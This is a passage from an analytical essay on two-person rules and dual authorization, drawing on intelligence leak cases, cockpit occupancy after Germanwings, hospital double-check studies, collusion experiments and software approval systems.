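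A narrower rule looks much more practical. If software required approval only when someone printed a highly classified report outside their assigned subject, and one printout in a hundred met that condition, about four full-time people could handle the requests, and they would have more reason to read each one. This rule would probably have caught Winner, but it might have missed Rahman if his job gave him a reason to read about Israel and Iran. It also would not stop someone from reading a report and writing down the contents.

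Exit searches can catch both paper and drives, but they work much better against people who steal repeatedly than against those who steal once. If guards search one person in a hundred at random, someone who carries out documents ten times a year for twenty years has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99^200) of being searched at least once while doing so. Someone like Winner, who did it once, has a 1 percent chance. Treating these figures as the chances of being caught assumes that guards find whatever is there, which is optimistic for a folded page. Martin's long history of taking documents suggests that searches were rare or easy to get through.

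### An administrator on an unguarded network

Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds hacking tools, and had also held administrator powers on its development network. His case is an exception to the expectation that leaks come from ordinary users whom a rule for administrators would miss. According to prosecutors, managers removed some of his administrator powers in April 2016 during a long workplace dispute. Within days he had secretly restored them, copied backup files and deleted records of his actions. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

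A two-person rule for administrators would have covered these acts, but the CIA doesn't appear to have had one on that network. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the network's security "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, removable media had no effective controls, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Even so, the network met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA had protected its main office network much better than the separate systems its operational units ran.

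Even if the CIA had installed dual authorization, the shared passwords would have undermined it, because one developer could have made a request from one account and approved it from another. Schulte's theft was therefore a kind of bypass that an agency can't fix just by adding an approval step.

The investigators could not tell how much he took, estimating between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the folder with the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the folder held newer and more usable ones, which would be odd if it had both. The leak was damaging enough for the CIA to shut down some operations, according to *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems*, a *Washington Post*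 report carried by IOL.

The expectation about ordinary users holds for Winner, Rahman and at least the paper part of Martin's collection. It also holds for Teixeira, who was a technician but mostly took what any reader on the classified network could have found. Extending the two-person rule to every administrator would not have helped in these cases. Schulte was an administrator who misused his powers, much as Snowden had, three years after the NSA announced a rule to prevent that. Extending the rule to printing would not have helped the CIA with him.

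### The colleagues who noticed

Teixeira maintained computer and communications systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod. In 2022 he began sharing classified intelligence on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed pages. His colleagues had several chances to stop him. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court, superiors saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him not to. In October they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence after he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. Early in 2023 a sergeant saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. He kept his access throughout, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet. He is serving a fifteen-year prison sentence.

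The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* explains that the secretary of the Air Force ordered an inspector general to examine the unit separately from the criminal case. The inspector general found that a few members of the unit knew enough to be worried but deliberately did not report everything because they feared that security officials would overreact. He concluded that the leak would probably have been several months shorter if they had come forward, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

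He also described night shifts of three people, who sometimes had to work alone for hours in other parts of the building. The unit did not monitor what people printed. The number of people on duty matters little if they don't have to stay together. No two-person rule is known to have covered Teixeira's reading and printing, so his case counts as a bypass. His colleagues' failure to report him resembles a failed check, but no rule paired them with him, and nobody had made them responsible for what he opened.

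Some of them may not have known what was prohibited. The unit's leaders had encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand the mission they supported. A technician who took an interest in intelligence could therefore seem keen rather than dangerous.

Teixeira's unit clearly fits the expectation that colleagues often don't report odd behavior, but the other cases add little support for it. Winner printed one page, and there was probably nothing odd to see. No public record shows that Martin's co-workers noticed him taking anything. In 2007 he wrote them an abusive letter, calling them "clowns" and warning that intruders were already inside their defenses, but prosecutors found it among his files and did not say whether he had sent it. At the CIA, managers knew about Schulte's behavior and had already taken away some of his powers, so silence among colleagues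 was not the main problem. The task force concluded that the agency had failed to recognize warning signs or to act on them in a coordinated way, and it blamed poor communication between offices such as security, medical services and human resources.

In a 2003 study for a Defense Department research center, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that staff were willing to report acts with an obvious link to security, such as giving documents to outsiders, but much less willing to report a colleague's drinking or other personal problems. Most of what people see before a leak is ambiguous, and training doesn't seem to solve this. Prosecutors in Martin's case quoted training that told staff they were responsible for speaking up if they believed someone was putting information in danger.

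Under dual authorization, an approver would be able to stop a leak more easily than a colleague who happens to notice something. Teixeira's colleagues had to go to security officials and possibly ruin a young airman's career. If he had needed someone's approval to open or print a report, that person could have stopped him by doing nothing or by asking for a reason.

### What the agencies changed

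The agencies mostly chose monitoring and tighter access over pairing.

The CIA's task force wanted software that records what users do, and proper audit records for servers, on the systems that lacked them. It complained that nobody had the authority to make sure all the agency's systems were secure, so nobody was accountable. For hacking tools, it recommended separating knowledge, tools and people, and strictly limiting access to those who needed it. The published recommendations don't include a two-person rule, though the CIA blacked out much of the report, and it's unclear how many recommendations the agency carried out. The public learned of the report only because prosecutors had used it as evidence, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from the office of Sen. Ron Wyden. In 2020 Wyden was still asking the director of national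 intelligence what he was doing about such failures.

The Air Force disciplined fifteen people in charge of Teixeira's unit, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also gave the intelligence group's work to other units. The Pentagon made broader changes after a review in mid-2023. It ordered its components to appoint officers to track Top Secret material, plan for equipment that detects phones and other devices in secure rooms, and set up a central office to oversee insider-threat monitoring. The Joint Staff shortened the distribution lists for some of its briefings. The officers who track Top Secret material add a second person to account for documents, but they do not approve each printout.

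Much less is known about the response to Martin and Winner. Booz Allen Hamilton, which employed Martin when the FBI arrested him and had earlier employed Snowden, hired former FBI director Robert Mueller to review its security. The NSA was already tightening its controls when it learned about Martin, and has not published a list of changes it made because of him. Its print records had worked well in Winner's case, which may be why it announced no new rule for printing.

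Monitoring was a reasonable choice for ordinary users, because it takes far less staff time than pairing and covers everybody at once. But it identified Winner and Rahman only after the secrets were out. It deters people who fear prison fairly well, but does little to stop those who accept prison or expect to be abroad by the time they are identified. Smaller access lists prevent leaks, because people can't print reports they can't open. But they also limit sharing, and after the attacks of September 2001, investigators blamed the agencies for not sharing enough.

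### The leaks that nobody can count

These cases can't show how well two-person rules prevent leaks, because the list contains only failures. Anyone at the NSA whom the rule deterred from copying a file would not be on it. The controls stopped nothing if the five known leaks were the only attempts, but they stopped 99 percent of attempts if there were 500.

Knowing the number of attempts would still not be enough, because a strong rule and a weak one can produce the same pattern of bypasses. Consider two imaginary agencies in which one partner in 1,000 would collude. At the first, only 10 percent of attempts have a way around the rule, and honest partners catch every other attempt they see. About 10 percent of attempts succeed, and 99 percent of those successes are bypasses. At the second, 90 percent of attempts have a way around the rule, and honest partners miss a fifth of what they see.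 About 92 percent of attempts succeed, and 98 percent of those successes are bypasses. An outsider who saw five leaks from each agency, all of them bypasses, could not tell which rule was excellent and which was nearly useless.

The list also leaves out successful thefts that nobody has discovered. In all five cases, the decisive clue came from outside the agency. Martin came to the NSA's attention because he had sent cryptic Twitter messages to two researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, and they passed the messages on, according to a Politico report relayed in Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019). If he hadn't sent them, he might have gone on taking documents for years. He sent the messages shortly before an anonymous group offered stolen NSA hacking tools for sale. A judge accepted the timing as part of the grounds for searching his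 Twitter account, in an opinion quoted in emptywheel's *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* (2018). Investigators don't currently think he was involved in the sale.

The other four cases came to light because someone published the material or was about to. A government that buys secrets from a spy doesn't publish them. The CIA's task force admitted that if Schulte had given the tools to a hostile state, the agency might still not have known about the loss, and that this was true of the vast majority of data on its operational systems. Known cases therefore overrepresent people who wanted an audience compared with those who wanted money, like John Walker.

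An agency could get better data from its approval system by counting near misses and refused requests, and checking how many of the refused requests were improper. The most direct measurement would be to send approvers improper test requests and count how many they approve. That would give the rate of failed checks without waiting for a real thief, but it wouldn't measure leaks through routes the rule doesn't cover.

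An agency could also learn a lot by introducing the rule at different sites on different dates, ideally in random order, and comparing the sites. Leaks are too rare to compare, so it would have to count lesser violations, such as copying files without a valid reason. Suppose each of 100 sites averages one such violation every ten years, and half of them adopt the rule, which halves their violations. In a year, the agency would expect 5 violations at the sites without the rule and 2.5 at the sites with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 sites, it would expect 50 and 25, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce.

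The data on violations would have to come from a source that works the same way at every site, such as a central audit of copying records. If the agency relied on reports from staff, the sites with partners might report more violations because more people were watching. The NSA converted its sites at different times in 2013, so it may have the records for a rough version of this comparison, but it has not published one.

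## Cockpits, hospital wards and bribery experiments

No nuclear or intelligence agency appears to have published a controlled test of the two-person rule. The best measurements come from cockpits, hospital wards and laboratories, where researchers can watch pairs at work or plant errors. Their results help to estimate the terms in the failure formula, mainly q, the chance that an honest partner fails to check, and r, the chance that a partner colludes. The figures should be applied to spies with care because, unlike a nurse who has drawn up the wrong dose, a spy does not want a colleague to notice.

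### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit soon after the aircraft reached cruising altitude. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, alone at the controls, put the aircraft into a steady descent and did not open the door when the captain asked to come back in. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

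Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Lubitz bypassed that check by waiting until the captain left the cockpit, and a strong door then kept the captain from returning. Regulators had required such doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, a report by a group that the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) convened, acknowledged that the rules had concentrated on attackers outside the cockpit and had not fully considered a threat from inside. It also described a case in the United States in 2012 where the manual lock helped, by keeping a pilot who had a sudden psychiatric illness from getting back into the cockpit.

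Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA advised airlines to keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant taking a pilot's place whenever one left. EASA's *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) was a temporary recommendation that let airlines choose "other equivalent mitigating measures", although news reports often called it a requirement. The practice was already mandatory in the United States. Germanwings' parent, Lufthansa, adopted it on the day of EASA's announcement, although its chief executive had just said it wasn't needed, according to Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015).

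The early case for the rule was that it was simple to adopt. The Conversation's *Germanwings crash* called it an easy fix that took minimal effort at the airlines already using it. The article also cited a similar EgyptAir crash in 1999 and at least eight other pilot suicides in the previous 40 years.

### The case against a second person

Pilots mostly disliked the idea. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, set out their objections in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016). Opening the door for two people instead of one would take longer and give passengers more warning. Some flight attendants, especially temporary staff, had passed weaker background checks than pilots, so the rule would admit more potential attackers to the cockpit. Someone with no knowledge of flying would also be unlikely to recognize a problem, let alone solve it.

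That last objection is the detection condition from nuclear custody, and it is a good one against subtle acts, since a flight attendant could hardly tell a sensible change of course from a sinister one. But the attendant's main job was to open the door. Someone who sees a pilot slumped over, or hears the captain hammering to get in, doesn't need to understand the instruments to know that the captain should come back. The task force described the role as limited to helping with the door. A suicidal pilot might still attack the attendant or keep them from the switch, so the protection was real but far from complete.

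EASA had promised to evaluate its advice, and in early 2016 it ran an online survey. EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) reports 3,784 respondents, but individual pilots gave 86 percent of the answers. To balance this, the agency built a sample of 268 that kept every airline, national authority and trade association but only a few individuals. In that sample, 81 found the measures effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. The survey recorded the opinions of people who chose to answer, many of whom the rule inconvenienced, and did not count incidents. When the task force looked for incidents a year earlier, neither EASA nor its American counterpart knew of any caused by a flight attendant's presence in the cockpit.

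EASA nevertheless relaxed its advice in July 2016. The new bulletin let each airline assess its own risks and then decide whether to use the rule. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) reproduced the bulletin for flight operators.

German airlines dropped the two-person cockpit rule in April 2017. Their association, the BDL, said an evaluation had found no gain in security and some new dangers, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). It counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 and only four pilot suicides, and argued that an attack from outside the cockpit remained a much greater danger. It also objected that an attendant in the cockpit couldn't help passengers in an emergency, and worried about "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Associated Press, 2017). Swiss International Air Lines, another Lufthansa subsidiary, abolished the rule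 from 1 May after its own review found that it did not improve flight safety (company statement in 50 Sky Shades, *SWISS*, 2017). The German airlines promised more mental health checks and psychological support instead, which resembles the nuclear services' screening but without the requirement that people work in pairs.

The BDL's comparison is weak. Most of those hijackings happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and the pilots' association itself wrote that no attempt to break through one had succeeded. The relevant figure is how many additional attacks the extra door openings would allow. If the crew coordinate the swap so that the attendant goes in as the pilot comes out, the door may open no more often than before. The count of suicides is also doubtful, because The Conversation found at least twice as many over a period half as long.

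A rough calculation shows how little the safety record could settle. Europe had one crash like Germanwings in about 14 years of locked cockpit doors. If that is the usual rate, and a second person would prevent half of such crashes, the rule saves one aircraft every 28 years. It is worth having if the extra door openings lead to fewer than one equally deadly attack in that time. American airlines had used the rule for about 14 years by 2015 with no known attack, but by the rule of thumb for zero events, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 3/14 a year, or about one attack every five years. Airlines therefore had to rely on judgment about how an attack might happen. On that basis the rule still looks worthwhile, because an attacker would have to get past the crew during the few seconds the door is open, at a time the crew controls, while a pilot alone in the cockpit who wants to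 crash the plane faces no obstacle.

### EASA changes its mind

In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 fell ill while alone in the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it. Lufthansa had once required a second person in the cockpit but had since changed the procedure. Spanish investigators said the incident highlighted the benefit of having a second person there, as AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports. *Single Pilot Operations?*, a commentary on the incident from Malta's air accident investigation bureau (BAAI), explains that an attendant could have noticed the illness, alerted the captain and helped the captain get in sooner.

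In May 2026 EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit at all times as its preferred approach. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites this incident, Germanwings and two others, and finds that airlines and countries using the rule have not encountered risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. The stated aim is to deal with a pilot who falls ill while alone, a case that involves no malice and leaves the second person no one to overpower. The bulletin also answers several earlier objections by specifying that the attendant should have more than a year's experience with the airline and some training, must stay out of the pilots' seats, and must know when to raise the alarm. Senior attendants should remain with the passengers. The advice still isn't mandatory, and an airline can depart from it by showing that other measures are equally safe.

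Four months later, two people in a cockpit were barely enough to prevent a crash. On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai aircraft bound for Tel Aviv allegedly attacked the captain with the emergency axe, planning to crash into the airport terminal. Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) cited flight-tracking data showing that the aircraft lost about 17,000 feet in around a minute. That early report said the wounded captain managed to open the door. Prosecutors later gave a different account, summarized by Pavithran (2026) in *flydubai incident*. They said a pilot travelling to fly the return leg saw the door opening and closing oddly, let himself in with the access code, and overpowered the attacker with help from a flight attendant and passengers. The investigation is continuing. On either account, the captain's resistance delayed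 the attacker, but people outside the cockpit had to stop him. A second person's resistance is much more effective if somebody outside can notice the struggle and get in.

### How well do qualified partners watch?

Research on crews with two trained pilots gives a better idea of q than the Germanwings debate, which was about whether anyone at all should be in the second seat.

In a simulator study published in 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen asked airline captains to feign a subtle incapacity during the approach to landing, without the first officers' knowledge. In about a quarter of the flights, the first officer failed to take over in time and the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The first officers were competent, the error was obvious and deadly, and in a real flight their own lives would have depended on correcting it. This failure rate is close to the 0.2 assumed for q in the first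 worked example.

Rank was probably part of the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. It found failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors in 31 of them, and the captain was flying in about four-fifths of the 37. The review can't show how often such failures occur, because it leaves out crews who caught the error and avoided an accident. But it fits the simulator result, and airlines responded to this kind of evidence by training junior pilots to speak up and captains to listen.

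Small departures from procedure go uncorrected far more often. For a 2010 NASA study, Key Dismukes and Ben Berman rode along on 60 airline flights and recorded about 900 deviations from procedure. Crews caught and corrected fewer than one in five. Most had no consequences, which is presumably why crews didn't correct them. An insider would want a malicious act to look like one of these deviations.

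### Two nurses and a syringe

Hospitals have tested the second check on a much larger scale. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before one gives them to the patient, especially medicines for children and high-risk drugs such as insulin and chemotherapy.

The second nurse's check can be independent or primed. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and the doctor has ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and the weight, works out 60 milligrams, and only then looks at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what the dose should be. If the first nurse has misread the weight as 21 kilograms and asks the second to confirm 105 milligrams, the second may see 105 milligrams in the syringe and agree without looking at the weight.

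*Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020), a review by Alain Koyama and colleagues, covered ten observational studies, two randomized trials on wards and one randomized trial in a simulated setting. Only three of the 13 studies were of good quality. One of those found that double-checking was associated with fewer errors, one found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Across the studies, nurses did the required double check for between 52 and 97 percent of doses. No study measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether or how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that there was insufficient evidence that checking by two nurses was better than checking by one.

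Johanna Westbrook, a co-author of the review, then led a much larger observational study, *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021). Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose identified errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records.

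| Doses | Number | How nurses checked them | Odds of an error with a double check, relative to doses without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 3,563 | 36 independent, 3,296 primed, 231 incomplete or not at all | 0.89 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double check optional | 1,577 | Nurses chose to double-check 416 | 0.71 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.95) |

Nurses double-checked more than 90% of the time when the rule required it, but they almost never did so independently, which is where most of the rule's value comes from. Where the hospital required a double check, the result is compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of an error to a one-fifth increase. The study observed only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

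The optional checks look better, perhaps because nurses thought harder about a check they chose to make than about one they had to make thousands of times. Or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful people, or had fewer patients at the time. An observational study can't fully separate these explanations, but the first is plausible, and it should worry anyone who plans to require a second signature on everything.

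The checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A hospital that double-checked 200 doses a day would spend about 21 hours a day doing so.

### What the trials imply for q

Randomized trials give a better estimate of what the second nurse adds. In a crossover trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, Australian wards for elderly patients switched between one nurse and two. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse let through about 71 percent of the errors that one nurse would have made (2.12 ÷ 2.98). Observers usually find far more than three errors per 1,000 doses on wards, so many errors probably went unrecorded in both groups. If the checks took as long as in Westbrook's hospital, preventing each error would have required about 124 hours of checking.

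Douglass and colleagues ran a simulation in 2018 with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. They planted two errors, a wrong dose for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug, and randomly assigned pairs to single or double checks. Nurses caught the wrong dose in 9 percent of single checks and 33 percent of double checks, and the wrong vial in 54 percent of single checks and 100 percent of double checks. If the first nurse in a double check was as likely to miss an error as a nurse checking alone, the second missed roughly three-quarters of the wrong doses that the first had missed (0.67 ÷ 0.91), and none of the wrong vials. These numbers are very uncertain because there were so few pairs. But the difference between the two errors makes sense, because a nurse can spot a wrong vial by comparing its name with the order, but has to redo a calculation to spot a wrong dose.

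So q may vary from close to zero to 0.7 or more within a single task. In the failure formula, with b at 0.1 and r at 0.001, a q of 0.7 raises an insider's chance of success from 28 percent to 73 percent. A q of zero lowers that chance to about 10 percent, nearly all of it from bypasses. A security planner would gain more by making wrong-dose checks work like wrong-vial checks than by adding a third person. For example, software could show an approver the actual files someone wants to copy next to the list a manager authorized.

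Checks sometimes find problems nobody planned to look for. In a 2020 study, Pfeiffer and colleagues observed 690 double checks of chemotherapy in Swiss hospitals, and nurses found inconsistencies in 22 of them. Nurses noticed about half of the inconsistencies because their own knowledge suggested that something was wrong, and a checker who only matched labels to paperwork would have missed those. Most of the inconsistencies came from a faulty order rather than a nurse's mistake.

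Ward results transfer fairly well to honest mistakes in any trade with routine checks. They probably overstate how well checks catch deliberate acts, which people try to disguise and which are rarer than the nurses' errors. People get worse at finding things that are rarely there. In a 2005 search task modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. An approver at an intelligence agency might go a whole career without seeing a real theft. Improper test requests would give approvers more targets to find, as well as measuring how often they fail.

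One difference favors security work. A nurse's check competes with patients who need attention now, and few systems administrators have anyone waiting in pain.

### Do two people cheat less than one?

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which two officials must decide together, in the hope that either one can refuse a bribe. If 40 percent of officials would take a bribe and each had an independent veto, only 16 percent of pairs would take it.

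Jan Schickora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) tested joint decision-making in a standard corruption game, in which one player can offer a payment to another, who plays an official and can return the favor with a decision that hurts other people. Corruption went up when two officials had to decide jointly. In the messages partners exchanged, Schickora found that arguments about their own profit crowded out arguments about the people they would harm. An official deciding alone might have refused out of guilt, but a partner could supply an excuse to accept.

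Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found something similar in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), with a simpler game:

1. Player A rolls a die in private and reports a number.
2. Player B sees A's report, rolls in private and reports a number too.
3. If the numbers match, each player earns that number in euros, so a double six is worth €6 to each. If they don't match, neither earns anything.

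Honest players would match one time in six and earn an average of €0.58 a round, but pairs in the experiment reported matches about 82 percent of the time. People who rolled twice on their own reported matches about 55 percent of the time. When a lie benefited only the other player, pairs reported matches about half as often as when both gained.

Later work supports the main pattern and shows where it weakens. Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig (2018) had people report die rolls alone and then in groups of three that could chat. The groups lied more, even when no member's pay depended on what the others reported, so discussion was enough to increase lying. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), by Margarita Leib and colleagues, pooled 123 samples totalling nearly 11,000 participants. People cheated together more when the stakes were higher and less when a third party would suffer.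 The more one partner lied, the more the other tended to lie, and lying increased as a task went on.

These games are a poor guide to the size of r for someone guarding a warhead or a key. Nobody in them could go to prison, the sums were small, and in the die game only the researchers lost money. In Weisel and Shalvi's version, neither player could see the other's die, so neither could check what the other reported. People who would misreport a die roll for a few euros are very common, while people who would sell secrets are very rare. The games are a much better match for minor violations. Two technicians who both get to go home once a job is finished share a small version of the players' incentive, and the launch officers at Malmstrom who passed around test answers had a larger one.

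The experiments do give another reason to doubt that partners decide independently, and they suggest some remedies. An organization shouldn't reward both partners for the same result, such as finishing on time, and it should let the second person refuse without discussing it with the first. Rotation also has experimental support. Klaus Abbink (2004) compared bribery games in which the same briber and official met every round with games that rematched them each time. Rematching cut bribes by almost half and the harmful decisions that followed by two-thirds. He rotated officials away from bribers, not from each other, but rotating partners should also keep them from building up trust in a crooked deal.

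### Sagan's argument against more guards

After September 2001, many people proposed hiring more guards for American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: people shirk when they think someone else will do the work, one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, and organizations take more risks when they believe they are well protected.

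If one guard misses 10 percent of intruders, two guards who work just as hard and whose misses are independent will together miss 1 percent. But if each shirks because the other is there, the benefit shrinks. Once each misses more than about 32 percent, the pair does worse than the single guard did, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10.

The hospital trials don't show shirking on that scale. Two nurses caught more errors than one in both Kruse's wards and Douglass's simulation, though the gain was far smaller than simple multiplication would suggest. Two other results come closer to Sagan's prediction. Westbrook found no detectable gain from required checks. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, compared pairs with people working alone on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem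 or gave wrong advice, pairs were not measurably less likely than individuals to go along with it. They may have shirked, or both people may have trusted the same faulty machine, which would be a shared cause of failure.

A primed check also lets one error mislead both people. Both nurses rely on the same misread weight, just as several crews at Minot relied on the same wrong schedule. Independent checks are a direct remedy, and probably the cheapest, since the second person is already there.

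Sagan's most distinctive point is that guards can themselves be the shared cause, because every new guard might be an insider. If one guard in 1,000 is willing to help a thief, the chance that a force includes at least one such guard is 1 percent for a force of 10 and 5 percent for a force of 50. This is a serious objection to hiring more people who can each do harm alone, but a much weaker one to the two-person rule. If 50 guards can only act in pairs, a thief needs two willing ones, and the chance that the force includes at least two is about 0.12 percent, which is lower than the risk from 10 guards who work alone. The advantage disappears if the second person has a way to act without the first, or if willingness spreads between partners as it did in the die games.

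Overconfidence is harder to measure. The reinforced cockpit door is a fair example, since regulators trusted it enough to overlook what a pilot could do behind it. The German airlines thought the two-person rule posed the same danger. But no one has shown that pilots or nurses take more risks because a colleague will check them, and the interval in Westbrook's study is too wide to settle the question.

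### Insider cases

Sagan and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, later collected real cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) and in an edited book, *Insider Threats*. The guide consists of warnings, including ones against assuming that conspiracies are impossible and that staff follow security rules.

Their most striking case is the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984. Two of her own bodyguards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot her in her garden. Both were Sikhs, and she had ordered an army assault on Sikhism's holiest temple that June. Security officials had moved Sikh guards away from her, but the guards returned after she objected. Satwant Singh reportedly got a post near Beant Singh's that morning by complaining of an upset stomach. Having two armed men on duty gave no protection, because they shared a grievance and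 had arranged to be posted together. Random assignment would have made the pairing much harder to arrange, though it wouldn't have removed the grievance.

Insiders have also conspired at nuclear sites. In 1998 a group at a major Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database of crimes in which insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of cases. That figure isn't r, because it covers only crimes that happened, where the conspirators had chosen each other, and leaves out insiders who considered approaching a colleague and decided against it. But it is far above one in 1,000, and a planner who ignores collusion is relying on the partners being strangers.

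Other cases in the collection support having a second person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Investigators thought it significant that he had spent long evenings alone in the secure laboratory in the weeks before the letters were mailed. A partner might not have understood every step of his work but could at least have said what he was doing there at night.

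## Approval enforced by software and the Bybit theft

In the hospital studies, nurses sometimes skipped the required second check because they could give the drug without it. Dual authorization in software prevents this by blocking an action until a second person approves it. An organization can then be nearly certain that someone clicked "approve", but much less certain that they understood what they were approving. In February 2025, thieves exploited this weakness to steal about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange.

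### One request from start to finish

The split codes on early nuclear weapon locks gave each person part of a secret, but in most approval software a server holds the power to act and people only tell it whether to go ahead. Google controls its own administrators this way, according to its account last updated in June 2024. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a similar system to its customers, and Anthropic's two-party control for model weights uses the same approach.

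Suppose an engineer at a company like Google needs to repair a damaged database that staff can't normally open:

1. The engineer asks for access and gives a reason. For Google's more sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress.
2. The system works out who is allowed to approve the request and notifies them. The engineer can't approve it alone.
3. An approver reads who is asking, what for and why, and then accepts or refuses.
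4. If the approver accepts, the system gives the engineer the extra powers for a limited time, typically less than a day at Google, and then takes them away.
5. The system logs the request, the approval and what the engineer did.

AWS handles the fourth step differently. According to *How Multi-party approval works*, the system carries out the one requested operation as soon as enough approvers have agreed, rather than opening a period of access. It doesn't wait for the remaining approvers, one of whom might have noticed a problem. A request expires after 24 hours, and silence counts as a refusal, which is a sensible default because a thief can't get a request through just by sending it when everyone is asleep.

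An engineer's reason for requesting access should be one that software can check. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on security, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend a reference to a specific support case or fault report instead of free text. The system can then confirm that the engineer opened the data of the customer who asked for help.

### What the approver agrees to

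An approver who grants an engineer eight hours of access to a database has to trust the engineer for all that time, and knows much less about what will happen than an approver who permits one command to delete one file. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer narrow requests where possible, and Google sends much of its administrators' work through "safe proxies", programs that will carry out only certain commands. Risky commands, such as deleting data, need a second person's approval, while harmless ones, such as listing how much memory a machine is using, do not.

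This saves approvers from reading hundreds of trivial requests. But Google says that some engineers resisted the proxies because they wanted to connect directly, and that a proxy is a central machine an attacker could try to take over. To limit the damage from such an attack, Google's proxies act with the engineer's powers and have no high privileges of their own.

An administrator who can't open a database alone might still change a program that reads it. Google closes this route by requiring a second person to review the code. Before software can run with access to sensitive data, Google's systems check that it was built from reviewed code. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, Google's paper on the control, says the aim is to prevent an employee who acts alone from reaching user data, directly or indirectly, without authorization. The control can slow early development and experiments, so Google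 lets some programs run without it and tries to keep those programs on separate machines from the sensitive ones.

Software doesn't remove the pressures that make honest partners agree too easily. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who feels unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. They write that a company will get little value from the system if it can't make it safe for employees to say no.

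### Any two of five

A rule that requires one particular person's approval fails when that person is on holiday. Most systems instead use "M of N" approval, in which any M people from a group of N can approve a request. In a 2 of 5 system, any of the ten possible pairs is enough.

The choice of M and N trades security against availability. In the hypothetical figures below, each approver is unavailable 10 percent of the time, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over each approver's account, and all these events are independent.

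| Approvals needed | Chance that too few approvers are available | Chance that the attacker controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.12% |
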